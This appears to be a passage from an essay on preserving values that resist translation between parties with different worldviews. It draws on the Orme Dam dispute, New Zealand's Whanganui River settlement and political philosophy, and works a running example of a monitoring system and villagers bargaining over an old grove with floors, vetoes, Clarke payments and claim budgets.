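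In its first 30 years of work on the dam, the bureau never formally acknowledged that the Yavapai were relevant to the decision. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 required federal agencies to compare the effects of several alternatives before acting, but the bureau didn't analyze the effects on the Yavapai until 1976. Its consultants reasoned that the tribe had survived earlier forced removals, so its culture must contain strong "survival elements" and would probably survive this one too. That conclusion caused a public outcry. The bureau began a new study in 1978 and later withdrew the old one.

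In *The Struggle for Water*, Espeland distinguishes the bureau's older engineers, who were committed to the dam, from younger employees committed to "rational choice" methods. The younger group designed the new study. They wanted to include effects that engineers had ignored because they were hard to quantify, and hoped a rigorous procedure would restore public trust.

### One scale for everything

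Their solution was *commensuration*, expressing different things in a common unit so that people can compare them. The economic analysis used prices. Another part of the study turned people's preferences into numbers based on how willing they were to trade one goal for another. A "Social Well-Being Account" rated and weighted each social effect, including flood reduction and the forced relocation of the Yavapai, and combined the results into one number for each plan.

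Suppose a dam scores +8 for flood reduction, with a weight of 3, and −10 for relocation, with a weight of 2. The total is 24 − 20 = 4, so the dam looks like an improvement. Raising the weight on relocation to 3 makes the total −6, but a large enough gain in flood protection would make it positive again. Whatever the weights, the method assumes that some amount of flood protection makes up for the relocation.

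The Yavapai rejected this assumption. A teenager told Espeland, "The land is our mother. You don't sell your mother." The Yavapai described their relationship with the reservation as "participating with the land", and believed they could have that relationship only with the land where their ancestors had lived and died.

A utility function can represent a refusal to sell at any price, for example by giving 10 points for keeping the land and at most 1 point for any sum of money. Espeland's objection goes further, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of a *constitutive incommensurable*, something that people can value properly only if they believe it has no equivalent. Someone who would name a price for a friendship has misunderstood friendship, and many Yavapai thought the same about pricing their land. Putting the land anywhere on the common scale, however high, therefore contradicted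 the value that the planners were trying to measure. Some officials and politicians thought the refusal to discuss a price was a bargaining tactic.

### What the study couldn't express

The study compared plans by their future consequences. The past is the same under every plan, so it had no effect on the comparison. After translation, the villagers' concern for the grove had no effect either.

Yet because of their history, the Yavapai saw their relocation as different from that of the white residents who would also have had to move. In the winter of 1875, the government marched about 1,400 people, most of them Yavapai, some 200 miles from Camp Verde to the San Carlos reservation, although officials had promised them they could stay at Camp Verde forever. Many died on the way. In 1903, President Theodore Roosevelt promised their descendants that nobody would force them off the Fort McDowell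 land. One Yavapai man asked Espeland where in all the studies it was written that you shouldn't break a promise.

Espeland thinks that a method based on consequences can't easily include such concerns, but this is only partly convincing. Orme Dam would have broken Roosevelt's promise and some other plans would not, so the planners could have added "breaks a promise" as a yes-or-no variable. Answering the objection to the common scale would have been much harder, because the planners would still have had to decide how much flood damage a broken promise was worth, and the Yavapai had already rejected that kind of comparison.

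The planners' final social report did briefly describe the history and used it to justify giving the land a large weight. However, the environmental impact statement and the most widely circulated briefings left the history out, so most readers saw the weight without the reasons for it.

The study also had no formal way to show whether the people who paid for a plan were the ones who benefited. Past policy had also affected the evidence people used. For nearly 80 years, the government had refused to help the Yavapai develop the reservation, or even to let them, because it expected to move them. Supporters of the dam then argued that the Yavapai were wasting the land. Estimating the land's value from its use at the time would have had the same problem as the translation based on foresters' old records.

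### Why the dam wasn't built

In September 1981, nearly 100 Yavapai walked 32 miles to the state capitol in temperatures up to 110 degrees Fahrenheit. They called it the second Trail of Tears, after the march of 1875. Later that year, Interior Secretary James Watt decided against Orme Dam. The government would instead raise one existing dam, replace another and build a new one elsewhere.

The planners' procedure deserves some credit for this. Espeland believes that nobody would have devised the compromise if NEPA hadn't required a range of alternatives, and that the government would surely have built Orme Dam if there had been no acceptable alternative. So the study helped to save the Yavapai's land by adding another plan, even though it misdescribed what they valued. But Espeland wasn't trying to explain why the government abandoned the dam, and we can't tell from her account how much of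 the effect came from the study and how much from the march or ordinary politics.

When she wrote in 1994, the Yavapai community was celebrating the decision every year with a pow-wow. But the bureau and other agencies were using, more widely than ever, the planning methods that the Yavapai had criticised.

The dispute also changed the Yavapai. Having to explain for years why their land was special made their account of it more self-conscious and detailed, and they came to see themselves as politically effective. Arguing about how to state the community's values seems to have changed how its members understood them, whereas the weighted sum and the Nash product take each party's utility function as fixed.

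Cooper's *Waters Resist* treats the dispute as a conflict between ontologies, in which modern thinking reduced water to H₂O and erased older ways of understanding it. The gap seems narrower in Espeland's account. Both sides could say which land would flood and who would have to leave, but they had no shared way to describe what leaving would mean. This looks more like Kuhn's local failure of translation than two separate worlds.

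### The river that became a legal person

The Whanganui River runs from the mountains of New Zealand's North Island to the Tasman Sea. The Whanganui iwi, the Māori people of the river, had fought since the 1870s for recognition of their relationship with it. A settlement became law in 2017. According to the NZ Herald, it included $80 million in financial redress, $30 million for a fund to improve the river's health and $1 million for a new legal framework.

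New Zealand law treats a river as a collection of separate things. Someone can own the bed as land, but rights to the water, fish and plants are separate, and officials regulate activities on the river under many statutes. The Whanganui iwi describe their river as a single being, and the New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* calls it Te Awa Tupua, "an indivisible and living whole" that includes physical and metaphysical elements. The Act also sets out four intrinsic values in Māori, each with an English version beside it. One is "I am the River and the River is me", which expresses an inalienable connection between the river and its people and a responsibility for its well-being.

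Parliament connected the two descriptions by making the river a legal person. Companies already had that status, which lets them own property and take part in legal proceedings. According to Kelly (2020), no country had given it to a river before. A legal person needs somebody to act for it, so the Act creates an office called Te Pou Tupua, the river's "human face", held by two people. The iwi with interests in the river nominate one and the government nominates the other. Both must act in the river's interests and consistently with the four values. The first two were Dame Tariana Turia and Turama Hawira (Finlayson and Albert, 2017, *First Te Pou Tupua appointed*).

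None of the four values mentions legal persons, rights or liabilities. Those terms come from the state's vocabulary, and the Act needs further rules to connect them to other laws. For example, the river counts as a public authority under the main law on resource management, as a body that can apply for charitable status, and as a registered collector of Māori cultural objects. For tax purposes, the river and the office that represents it are the same person. These rules resemble the bridging axioms that join two ontologies, and drafters had to write each one separately.

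### What the river's new status leaves alone

This arrangement kept more of one side's description than the Arizona study did. Nobody had to express the river's spiritual importance as a price or a weight. Officials who use certain powers in ways that affect the river must "recognise and provide for" its status and values. Under some other laws, they have a weaker duty to have "particular regard" to them. Any written decision or report their work requires must explain how they met whichever duty applied.

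But the Act leaves much of the older legal order in place. Unless it expressly provides otherwise, it doesn't limit existing private property rights in the river or affect rights to its water, fish or plants. The river received only the parts of its bed that the government owned. Officials must still act in line with the purpose of the law they are applying, and they keep their existing discretion. They may treat the river's values as decisive, but they don't have to. Under these provisions alone, an official could recognise the river as a living whole, explain in writing how they had done so, and still approve a use of it that the iwi oppose.

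The settlement describes the river as indivisible but leaves its ownership divided. For anyone who takes that description literally, this is a serious loss, and the iwi bear most of it because existing users keep their rights. A defender could reply that a bill to cancel those rights might never have passed, and that Parliament can add to the river's powers later.

Lawmakers have continued to use the new category. In July 2026, New Zealand's Parliament amended the list of laws under which the river counts as a public body. A later bill, the *Ngā Hapū o Te Iwi o Whanganui Claims Settlement Bill*, has a clause for land whose legal description may include part of the riverbed that belongs to Te Awa Tupua. This is evidence that the translation works as law, but it doesn't show whether officials decide differently because of it or whether the river is healthier.

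### What two cases are worth as evidence

The two cases show that a concern can be lost when the shared description has no variable for it, or has one whose form contradicts it. Even a concern that the description includes in full may have little influence on decisions. In both disputes, the side whose terms were less familiar to officials had to do most of the explaining and had the most to lose if the explanation failed.

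Two cases can't show how often this happens, especially because neither was chosen at random. People study Orme Dam partly because the Yavapai became visible and won. They were absent from the planning documents for 30 years, and a community that never appeared in them might leave little for a scholar to find. Such losses could be far more common than the ones we know about.

We can also learn little from the human settlements about minds less like ours. The Yavapai and the planners could interview one another in English, and both knew what it was to have a home and a family. When the study failed to convey what the Yavapai meant, they could march to the capitol and appeal to the public directly. The monitoring system and the villagers have no such common background, so translation between them would probably be harder than the human cases suggest.

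### Habermas: translate before the official decision

Political philosophers have long argued about how people with different worldviews can make laws together. John Rawls held that citizens may give religious reasons in political debate if, in due course, somebody offers public reasons that support the same conclusion. Habermas, in *Religion in the Public Sphere*, found this too demanding for ordinary citizens. Many believers can't find secular versions of their reasons, and some think it would be wrong to set their faith aside when deciding what justice requires.

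Habermas therefore moved the translation requirement from individual citizens to state institutions. Citizens can argue in religious language in public debate, but parliaments, courts, ministries and administrations may use only reasons in a language equally accessible to everyone. He even said that the president of a parliament should have the power to strike religious justifications from the minutes. Religious arguments can still influence the law, but only if someone translates them before they reach these institutions.

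The burden of translation looks unequal, because secular citizens already speak the language used in official politics. Habermas accepted that believers have had to do difficult work, such as reconciling their faith with modern science and with the priority of secular reasons in politics. He replied that secular citizens, in turn, must take seriously the possibility that a religious argument contains some truth, and help to find a version that others can assess. They can't do this honestly if they see religion as a relic of earlier times.

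Not everyone thinks this solves the problem, or that there was a problem to solve. Holst and Molander, in *Jürgen Habermas on Public Reason and Religion*, examine whether believers carry an extra burden that calls for compensation. James Gordon Finlayson, in *Rawls and Habermas on Religion and Public Reason*, argues that Habermas's objections don't apply to Rawls when we read him properly. He adds that nearly all commentators find the two positions essentially the same.

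Sharing the work of translation also doesn't guarantee that the meaning is preserved. One Fort McDowell resident told a reporter that God had promised the Yavapai this land and no other. A secular translation might be that removal would destroy a close community deeply attached to its home. This is a good reason against the dam, and any official could understand it. But it could also support moving the whole community together and paying it generously, which the original statement rules out.

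Habermas partly conceded the point. He thought religious traditions might contain insights that secular society hasn't yet absorbed, and he denied that philosophers could decide for themselves which parts of a doctrine are rational. Vander Schel, in *Jürgen Habermas on the (Non-)Translatability of Religious Meaning*, traces his growing recognition that religious meaning can't be fully reduced to other terms. Yet he kept the filter because he feared that without it a religious majority could impose laws for reasons the minority could not assess. His argument for accepting the loss depends on the official language being open to all sides. The villagers' translated goal would fail that test, since canopy classes and costs were the system's own terms.

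### Sunstein: agree on the result

Sometimes nobody has to translate the deeper reasons at all. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, describes *incompletely theorized agreements*, in which people accept a result and a modest explanation for it without agreeing on a general theory. For example, people may support protecting endangered species because they feel obligations to nature, because they want stable ecosystems, or because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. (This is close to what Mongin calls spurious unanimity, but Sunstein sees much more value in it.)

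His most detailed example is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment the offenders deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted sentences based on deterrence, but there was no evidence linking small changes in punishment to changes in crime. The commission gave up on both theories and based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past.

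One advantage is that the losers lose less. If a court rules against someone without rejecting their whole view of the world, they can accept the decision and hope to win next time. Sunstein also thinks that busy officials who have to keep working together often can't do better. But he warns that such an agreement may be unjust, and that the commission may have built past ignorance or prejudice into its guidelines. The consultants of 1976 illustrate that danger, since they used earlier removals of the Yavapai to make another seem acceptable.

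The Whanganui settlement resembles a different kind of agreement that Sunstein describes, in which people accept a general principle and leave its meaning in particular cases open. A minister could support the law without believing that the river has metaphysical elements, and the law doesn't settle how much those elements should count when someone wants to use the river. Sunstein points out that people who never took part in such an agreement often end up deciding what it means. Here, many of them are officials who work mainly in the older legal vocabulary.

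The villagers and the system could agree on "keep" in this way. They would find it harder to agree on the modest explanation that Sunstein also expects, because even "it protects the grove" uses a term that only one side has.

### Muldoon: bargain from different perspectives

In *Perspectives That Matter*, a review of the philosopher Ryan Muldoon's work, Fumagalli (2019) observes that theories of public reason tend to assume that disagreement doesn't go very deep. Muldoon starts from a deeper kind of disagreement. Syndicate's symposium on his book *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World* says that citizens with different perspectives have "markedly different ontologies" and different procedures for evaluating social situations. They may not even agree about what their conflict is.

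In *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World*, Muldoon proposes that people with different perspectives bargain with each other. They don't need a common theory of justice, because each can judge an offer from their own perspective. He wants political theory to focus less on justifying ideal principles and more on discovery and experiment, and he expects people to revise the social contract as they learn.

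This is close to own-terms evaluation, with more emphasis on finding new plans. Suppose again that the grove stands in the eastern half of the wood, and someone suggests clearing only the western half. If the points for age and cost change in proportion to the area, the system gets 8, halfway between its scores for "clear" and "keep". The villagers get 6 for the grove and 2 for the half that remains old, for a total of 8. The two scores add up to 16, the same as for "keep", but their product is 64 instead of 60. Maximizing the Nash product would therefore select the new plan, and the parties could find it with a map and their own scores, without a common word for the grove.

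*Diversity, toleration and recent social contract theory* raises two objections to Muldoon's view that also matter here. His principle for dividing the benefits of cooperation may be too vague or allow so much inequality that many people would reject it. He also tends to treat those benefits as gains from trade, although people gain from cooperation in other ways.

A party can evaluate every offer in its own terms and still object to being made an offer. One Yavapai leader asked a reporter, "How do you negotiate honor?" and said that the Yavapai never would. But refusing to bargain protects a party only if the others need its consent. The Yavapai expected that without a deal the government might take their land by force, as it had before, so the no-agreement point was itself part of the injustice they were protesting.

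## Protecting values that cannot be translated

A party whose consent the others need can turn down a plan without explaining why. The villagers could use this veto to protect the grove even if the monitoring system never had a concept of a grove. Other safeguards work without a full translation. All of these safeguards impose a burden, usually on the party that doesn't share the value, and some can fail for years before anyone notices.

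### A second check on the planner's choice

The mildest safeguard is to let the planner use the merged utility function but treat its choice as a proposal. Before anyone acts, the parties compare the proposal with the closest alternatives in their own terms. In the wood example, this check would change the choice from "thin" to "keep".

This takes much less of the villagers' time than scoring every plan, but it only catches plans that the translation overrates. If the translation had ranked "keep" fiftieth out of a hundred plans, nobody would have looked at it. The check also relies on the villagers' forecasts, so it helps to record them and compare them with how the villagers score the wood afterwards. If the scores repeatedly fell short of the forecasts, that would show the check isn't working, though several groves might be gone by then.

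### Floors and side constraints

A *floor* excludes any plan that a party scores below a set minimum, however highly the other parties score it. A floor of 5 for the villagers leaves only "keep", because they give "thin" 4 points and "clear" none. The system then gets 1 point less than it would from "thin" and 4 less than from "clear". The floor has to apply to the villagers' own scores. If it applied to their translated scores, "keep" and "thin" would both pass with 7 points, and the planner would still choose "thin".

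Five points on the villagers' scale means nothing to anyone else, but they can state the same floor without numbers. A plan passes if they like it at least as much as an even chance of "keep" or "clear". This test gives the same result whatever unit or zero they use, so it doesn't require comparing their scale with the system's.

A floor on the expected score protects less than it seems to. If the planner may choose by lottery, the plan with the highest translated sum that meets the floor is to thin the wood with probability 5/6 and keep it with probability 1/6. The villagers' expected score is then exactly 5, even though the grove has only a one in six chance of being kept. Applying the floor to every possible result would prevent this, but no real plan can guarantee that a storm won't bring down the grove, so the villagers would have to decide how much risk to accept. In an old wood, limiting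 the risk of losing the grove to 5 percent is equivalent to a floor of 9.7 on the expected score.

A floor resembles the philosopher Robert Nozick's *side constraint*. Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights* (2021) explains this as a limit on actions, under which nobody may violate another person's rights. A utilitarian might include a violated right in the total of harms and benefits, but Nozick kept rights out of that total. According to Essential Scholars (2022), his reason was that using one person for another's ends ignores that each is a separate person with only one life. This reasoning supports the villagers' claims more than the monitoring system's, since it isn't clear that the system is a person in Nozick's sense. A side constraint also avoids putting a price on the protected thing, which many of the Yavapai objected to.

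Because side constraints limit actions, the parties can often state them in shared terms. The system can obey "no machinery east of the stream" without any concept of a grove. But such a rule covers only the dangers the parties thought of. The system could kill the trees by draining the stream without breaking the rule. If the grove declines even though everyone has obeyed the rules, that suggests the rules are missing something.

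### Reserved areas

The parties can also divide control, so that each decides alone in its own area. Suppose the villagers control the eastern half of the wood, where the grove stands, and the system controls the rest. The villagers leave their half standing and the system clears its own. Each party gets 8 points, as in the earlier plan to clear only the western half, but neither has to propose the plan or score it for the other.

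Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, argues that protected areas of this kind are missing from bargaining theory. The Nash product depends on each side's fallback, which is what it gets if talks fail. The theory usually treats this fallback as fixed, but events during the talks can change it. For example, someone who receives a threat may call the police instead of going home. Critch suggests that a fallback stays fixed only if something protects it, such as a fence, a firewall, a national border or a norm that people may do as they like at home. He presents this as a research idea and doesn't prove a theorem.

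With the eastern half reserved, the villagers can reject any offer and still have the grove's 6 points. But the division also protects the system. If both parties are sure of 8 points without a deal, the system has no reason to accept "keep", which gives it 6. The villagers then lose half of the old wood, which is worth 2 points to them and which they would have kept under either compromise rule.

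Actions on one side of the boundary can also affect the other. Clearing the western half might expose the grove to wind, and the first sign of failure would be damage near the boundary. Some things people value, such as a promise, have no location to reserve, and others, such as the Whanganui River, run through everyone's land.

### Waiting before an irreversible plan

"Clear" and "thin" both destroy the grove for good, while "keep" leaves the other two plans available next year. If the parties act now on the translated scores, they choose "thin", for a total of 11 points in their own terms. If they wait and the translation becomes accurate, they choose "keep", for a total of 16. If the translation doesn't improve, they can thin the wood later. Suppose the system loses 1 point from the delay. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of a better translation is above one in five, because the possible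 gain is 5 points. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a related argument in 1974 about developing natural land when better information may arrive later.

The parties may disagree about which plans are irreversible. In the system's terms, thinning can be undone, because the canopy will close again in time. The rule therefore has to cover any plan that either party considers irreversible. The rule also gives the villagers a reason to call every translation inadequate, since they get the plan they prefer while the delay lasts. A deadline would limit this, but it might come before the translation is good enough.

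A planner can detect some of the cases where it should wait if it keeps the range of possible values instead of averaging them. An old canopy is worth 10 to the villagers with the grove and 4 without it. With this range in place of the average of 7, the sum for "thin" is between 11 and 17, and the sum for "keep" is between 10 and 16. As long as either plan might be the only one the grove survives, neither plan is better in every case. The planner's preferences are then incomplete, and it can ask the villagers about the two plans instead of acting on a one-point difference between the averages.

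A system that allows incomplete preferences may leave almost everything unranked and have to ask for guidance constantly. Somebody also has to decide how to combine these preferences. *Social Choice Under Incomplete, Cyclic Preferences* compares many rules for doing so and suggests that formal axioms may not settle which is best. The choice depends partly on how much power and protection people want to give minorities.

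### Adding a grove detector

The villagers' problem comes from a missing variable, so they could try to supply it. Suppose they teach the system to predict whether the grove will survive each plan. This grove detector marks "keep" as kept and "thin" and "clear" as lost, and each mark is right with probability q. The planner then adds 6q points to "keep" for the grove and 6(1 − q) points to each of the others. The sums become:

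- "clear": 16 − 6q
- "keep": 10 + 6q
- "thin": 17 − 6q

"Keep" wins once the detector's accuracy, q, exceeds 7/12, or about 58 percent. Under the Nash product, the threshold is about 59 percent. A detector slightly better than a coin toss is therefore enough to save the grove, even though it recovers only about 3 percent of the variance lost in translation.

The required accuracy is low because the villagers value the grove highly and the system has little preference between "keep" and "thin". If the grove were worth g points, q would have to exceed ½ + 1/(2g), which is 75 percent for a grove worth 2 points. If the grove were worth 1 point or less, "thin" would never have the lower sum, even with a perfect detector.

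A planner that can search through many plans needs a much better detector. Suppose q is 90 percent and there are twenty ways to thin the wood, all of which destroy the grove. If the detector's errors are independent, it has an 88 percent chance of marking the grove as kept under at least one of these plans. The planner would give that plan a sum of 16.4, compared with 15.4 for "keep", and would choose it. The parties should therefore test the detector on the plans the planner selects, as they would test a translation.

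### Claims that nobody else can check

The main objection to these safeguards is that they invite exaggeration. If the system has no concept of the grove, the system's owners can't tell whether the grove is worth 6 points to the villagers. Suppose it is worth only 0.5. The table compares the outcomes if the villagers tell the truth and if they claim 6.

| Plan | System | Villagers, true score | Truthful sum | Sum if they claim 6 |
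|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Keep | 6 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 16 |
| Thin | 7 | 4 | 11 | 11 |

The lie changes the choice from "thin" to "keep", so the villagers gain 0.5 points and the system loses 1. A floor also gives the villagers a reason to lie. If they tell the truth, "thin" easily passes the test of being at least as good as an even chance between "keep" and "clear", but they could exclude "thin" by claiming to hate it.

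Ignoring every claim about the grove would be a poor response. When the grove is worth 6, ignoring a true claim leads to "thin" and reduces the total from 16 to 11. Believing a false claim reduces the total only from 11 to 10.5. With these numbers, believing the villagers is better on average unless more than ten in eleven claims are false. But a policy of believing people encourages them to lie, and a false claim could do much more damage if the other party had more at stake, so it would be better to make lying unprofitable.

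### Clarke payments

In *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, Clarke (1971) worked out a way to charge people for the effect of their claims on everyone else. *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* (Tideman and Tullock, 1976) illustrates it with three voters choosing between two options, A and B. The first would pay $30 to have A instead of B, the second would pay $60 to have B, and the third would pay $40 to have A. A wins by $70 to $60. Without the first voter, B would have won by $60 to $40, so the first voter pays the $20 difference. Without the third, B would have won by $60 to $30, so the third pays $30. The second pays nothing, because that vote didn't change the result.

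None of the three voters gains by lying. If the second voter claimed that B was worth $100, B would win, but that voter would owe $70 for something worth $60. If the first voter claimed that A was worth only $15, B would win, and that voter would miss the chance to get A, worth $30, for $20.

In the wood, the system would choose "clear" and get 10 points if the villagers made no claims. It gets 6 from "keep" and 7 from "thin", so the villagers must pay the difference, which is 4 points for "keep" or 3 for "thin". If the grove is worth 0.5 to them, "keep" leaves them with 4.5 − 4 = 0.5 points and "thin" with 4 − 3 = 1, so they do best by telling the truth and getting "thin". If it is worth 6, "keep" leaves them with 6 points and "thin" with 1. Because each payment equals the system's loss, the best plan for the villagers after paying is always the one with the highest combined score.

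The payment has to be wasted or given to outsiders, not to the system. Tideman and Tullock explain that voters who received the money would adjust their claims to get a larger share of it. When the grove is worth 0.5, the villagers pay 3 points and the system pays 0.5 for preventing "keep". The two parties therefore give up 3.5 points to prevent a lie that would have reduced their combined value by 0.5. Payments are usually small in a large group, because a single vote rarely changes the result, but two parties are the worst case.

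The villagers might also object to paying for "keep" when nobody does anything to the wood. Fryxell's *A Solution to the Public Good Provision Problem* makes a related criticism of Clarke's scheme, that it can charge people even if nothing is produced.

### The currency is a shared term

The parties can't hand over points, so they need a currency that both value. Money might work in the wood, because the system's utility function already includes cost. The villagers would only have to say how much they would pay to keep a grove, not explain what a grove is. But both ontologies must contain a term for the currency, so two parties with nothing like money in common couldn't use the scheme.

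Pivato (2011), in *A fair pivotal mechanism for nonpecuniary public goods*, argues that Clarke payments work badly for things people value for non-financial reasons, such as parks and wilderness. The scheme assumes that each extra dollar matters as much as the last, which is unrealistic for large payments. It also gives rich people more influence, because they can bid more than poor people whose preferences are equally strong. A poor village bargaining with a wealthy company's machine would therefore have good reason to refuse the scheme.

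Pivato deals with the first problem by replacing payments with lotteries. Each voter who changes the result has some chance of paying a fixed fee. A 40 percent chance of the fee is always twice as bad as a 20 percent chance, even if money matters more to people when they have less of it. He deals with the second problem by dividing voters by wealth and adjusting each group's fee over a series of referendums until all groups have the same average influence. This requires a large population, and it assumes that the strength of people's political preferences doesn't depend on their wealth. The village and the system could use the lotteries, but they would have no statistics for setting the fees, which determine how much each side's claims count.

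In the discussion of Critch's post on boundaries, John Wentworth argued that a resource like money removes the need to compare people's utilities, as long as the amounts are small enough that each side's utility changes roughly in proportion to them. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the amounts would be too large in the cases that matter most, such as superintelligent machines deciding what to do with the resources of the universe. Wentworth guessed that a weaker condition might be enough, but neither had worked it out.

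Tideman (1983), in *An experiment in the demand-revealing process*, found that Clarke's method was time-consuming but not otherwise difficult when groups of 10 to 60 tried it. The results differed from those of majority rule in about a tenth of cases. Many participants liked being able to express how much they cared, while others strongly resisted giving up equal votes. Lalley and Weyl are more pessimistic in *Quadratic Voting*, where they say experience has shown that the exact scheme is usually impractical.

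Floors are still necessary with Clarke payments. Tideman and Tullock admit that their process could let a group tear down someone's house to build a park if the others' reported gains added up to more than the occupant's loss. Compensating the loser would encourage people to exaggerate their losses, so Tideman and Tullock expect voters to want constitutional limits on what anyone may propose.

### Limited budgets of claims

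Parties that face many decisions can discourage exaggeration without a currency. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) considers two people who repeatedly choose between two options. Each person's preference is equally likely to be strong or weak. On a single decision, both would always claim to feel strongly. The solution is to require each person to claim a strong preference on exactly half of the decisions. Anyone who exaggerates a weak preference then has one fewer claim to use on a decision they care about more.

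Suppose the village and the system have twelve woods to decide about. Each wood has a grove, which is worth 6 points to the villagers in three of the woods and 0.5 in the rest, and the villagers may make exactly three strong claims. If they use one on a grove worth 0.5, they gain half a point there but lose 6 points in another wood, so they do better by telling the truth.

Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that, as the number of decisions grows, the fraction of lies shrinks toward zero and the results approach those of an efficient rule applied to honest claims. Their method doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, had to loosen a bound in the definition of truthfulness, but the main theorem still holds.

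The budget has to match how often people really feel strongly, which the system's owners can't estimate for the villagers if the owners have no concept of a grove. Suppose the villagers get three claims for twelve groves. If five groves are precious, two of them will be lost. If only one is precious, the villagers can use the other two claims to lie. The theorem also treats the decisions as independent, but the last grove in a valley may be worth much more than the first. Budgets also don't help parties who share only one wood.

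Storable votes apply the same idea to elections. In Casella's *Storable Votes*, each voter has a fixed number of votes to spend across several decisions, so a minority can concentrate its votes on what it cares about most. Experiments in *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman) found that minorities tended to win only when they cared strongly and the majority cared little, as the theory had predicted. *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) used data from student elections to estimate the effect of one bonus vote. A minority with particularly intense preferences won at least one contest with a probability of 15 to 30 percent, and when it won, total welfare rose with a probability of 85 to 95 percent.

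These results are encouraging for society as a whole, but the minority still won nothing at least 70 percent of the time, which is poor protection for something irreplaceable. A few outright vetoes would protect it better. Casella (2006) mentions jury selection as another process where the strength of preferences can matter. Each side's lawyers may reject a limited number of jurors without giving a reason. A similar right could help a party with an untranslatable concern, because the party would not have to explain its objection.

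### Evidence from past choices

The system's owners could also look at what the villagers have given up for groves. If the village once saved a grove by felling all the old trees around it, it gave up the 4 points for an old wood. The grove must therefore have been worth at least 4 points to the village, which rules out a value of 0.5.

This evidence shows only how much the villagers value the grove relative to other things they value. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) points out that behavior can't determine the scale of a utility function. The village's history therefore can't show how many of the system's points the grove is worth.

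The owners could also misread the evidence because they lack the concept they are trying to assess. The system's records of the same episode would show that the village felled old trees and got nothing for it, so the owners might conclude that the villagers don't care about old woods. If the villagers know people will study their choices, they may also make a show of protecting groves when they give up little by doing so.

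### When no plan is left

Too many safeguards can leave the parties with no plan to choose. If the system insists on at least 7 points and the villagers on at least 5, no plan meets both floors. The risk grows quickly with the number of parties. Suppose ten parties each have a 20 percent chance of vetoing any given plan, independently of one another. Each plan then has about an 11 percent chance of surviving, and the chance that three plans are all vetoed is 71 percent. With two parties, that chance is only 5 percent. Clarke made a similar point about markets for public goods, where requiring everyone's explicit agreement can make bargaining prohibitively expensive.

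The outcome of a deadlock determines who benefits from the vetoes. If the wood stays as it is, the villagers get the "keep" outcome and have no reason to lower their floor. If the system's owners are then allowed to clear the wood, the floor gives the villagers no protection.

The parties can prevent deadlock by limiting how many plans each can veto. Alamdari and colleagues adapt the economist Hervé Moulin's *proportional veto core* to choosing a policy for people who share a description of states and actions but want different things. Roughly, this rule lets any x percent of the people veto x percent of the options, and at least one option always remains. With two parties and three plans, each party can veto one plan. The villagers veto "clear" and the system vetoes "keep", its lowest-scoring plan. Only "thin" is left, so the villagers lose the grove because "thin" scores one point higher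 than "keep" for the system.

*$k$-Approval Veto* (2025) describes a related standard for protecting minorities. If more than n/m of the n voters rank one of m options last, that option shouldn't win. If more than 2n/m voters have the same two options at the bottom, neither should win. With three options, the villagers would therefore have to make up more than two thirds of the voters to be sure of blocking both "thin" and "clear". If the list had nine plans that destroyed the grove and one that saved it, the villagers would need more than nine tenths. Whoever writes the list can therefore weaken the veto by adding more plans that destroy the grove.

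Alternatively, both parties could start with high floors and lower them together until some plan passes. On the scales used here, if both floors start at 10 and fall at the same rate, "keep" passes first, when they reach 6. But if each party lowers its floor by the same share of the range between its best and worst plans, "thin" passes first. Which plan passes first again depends on how the parties compare their scales.

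The parties should look for more plans before lowering any floor. Clearing only the western half gives each party 8 points, which meets both the villagers' floor of 5 and the system's floor of 7.
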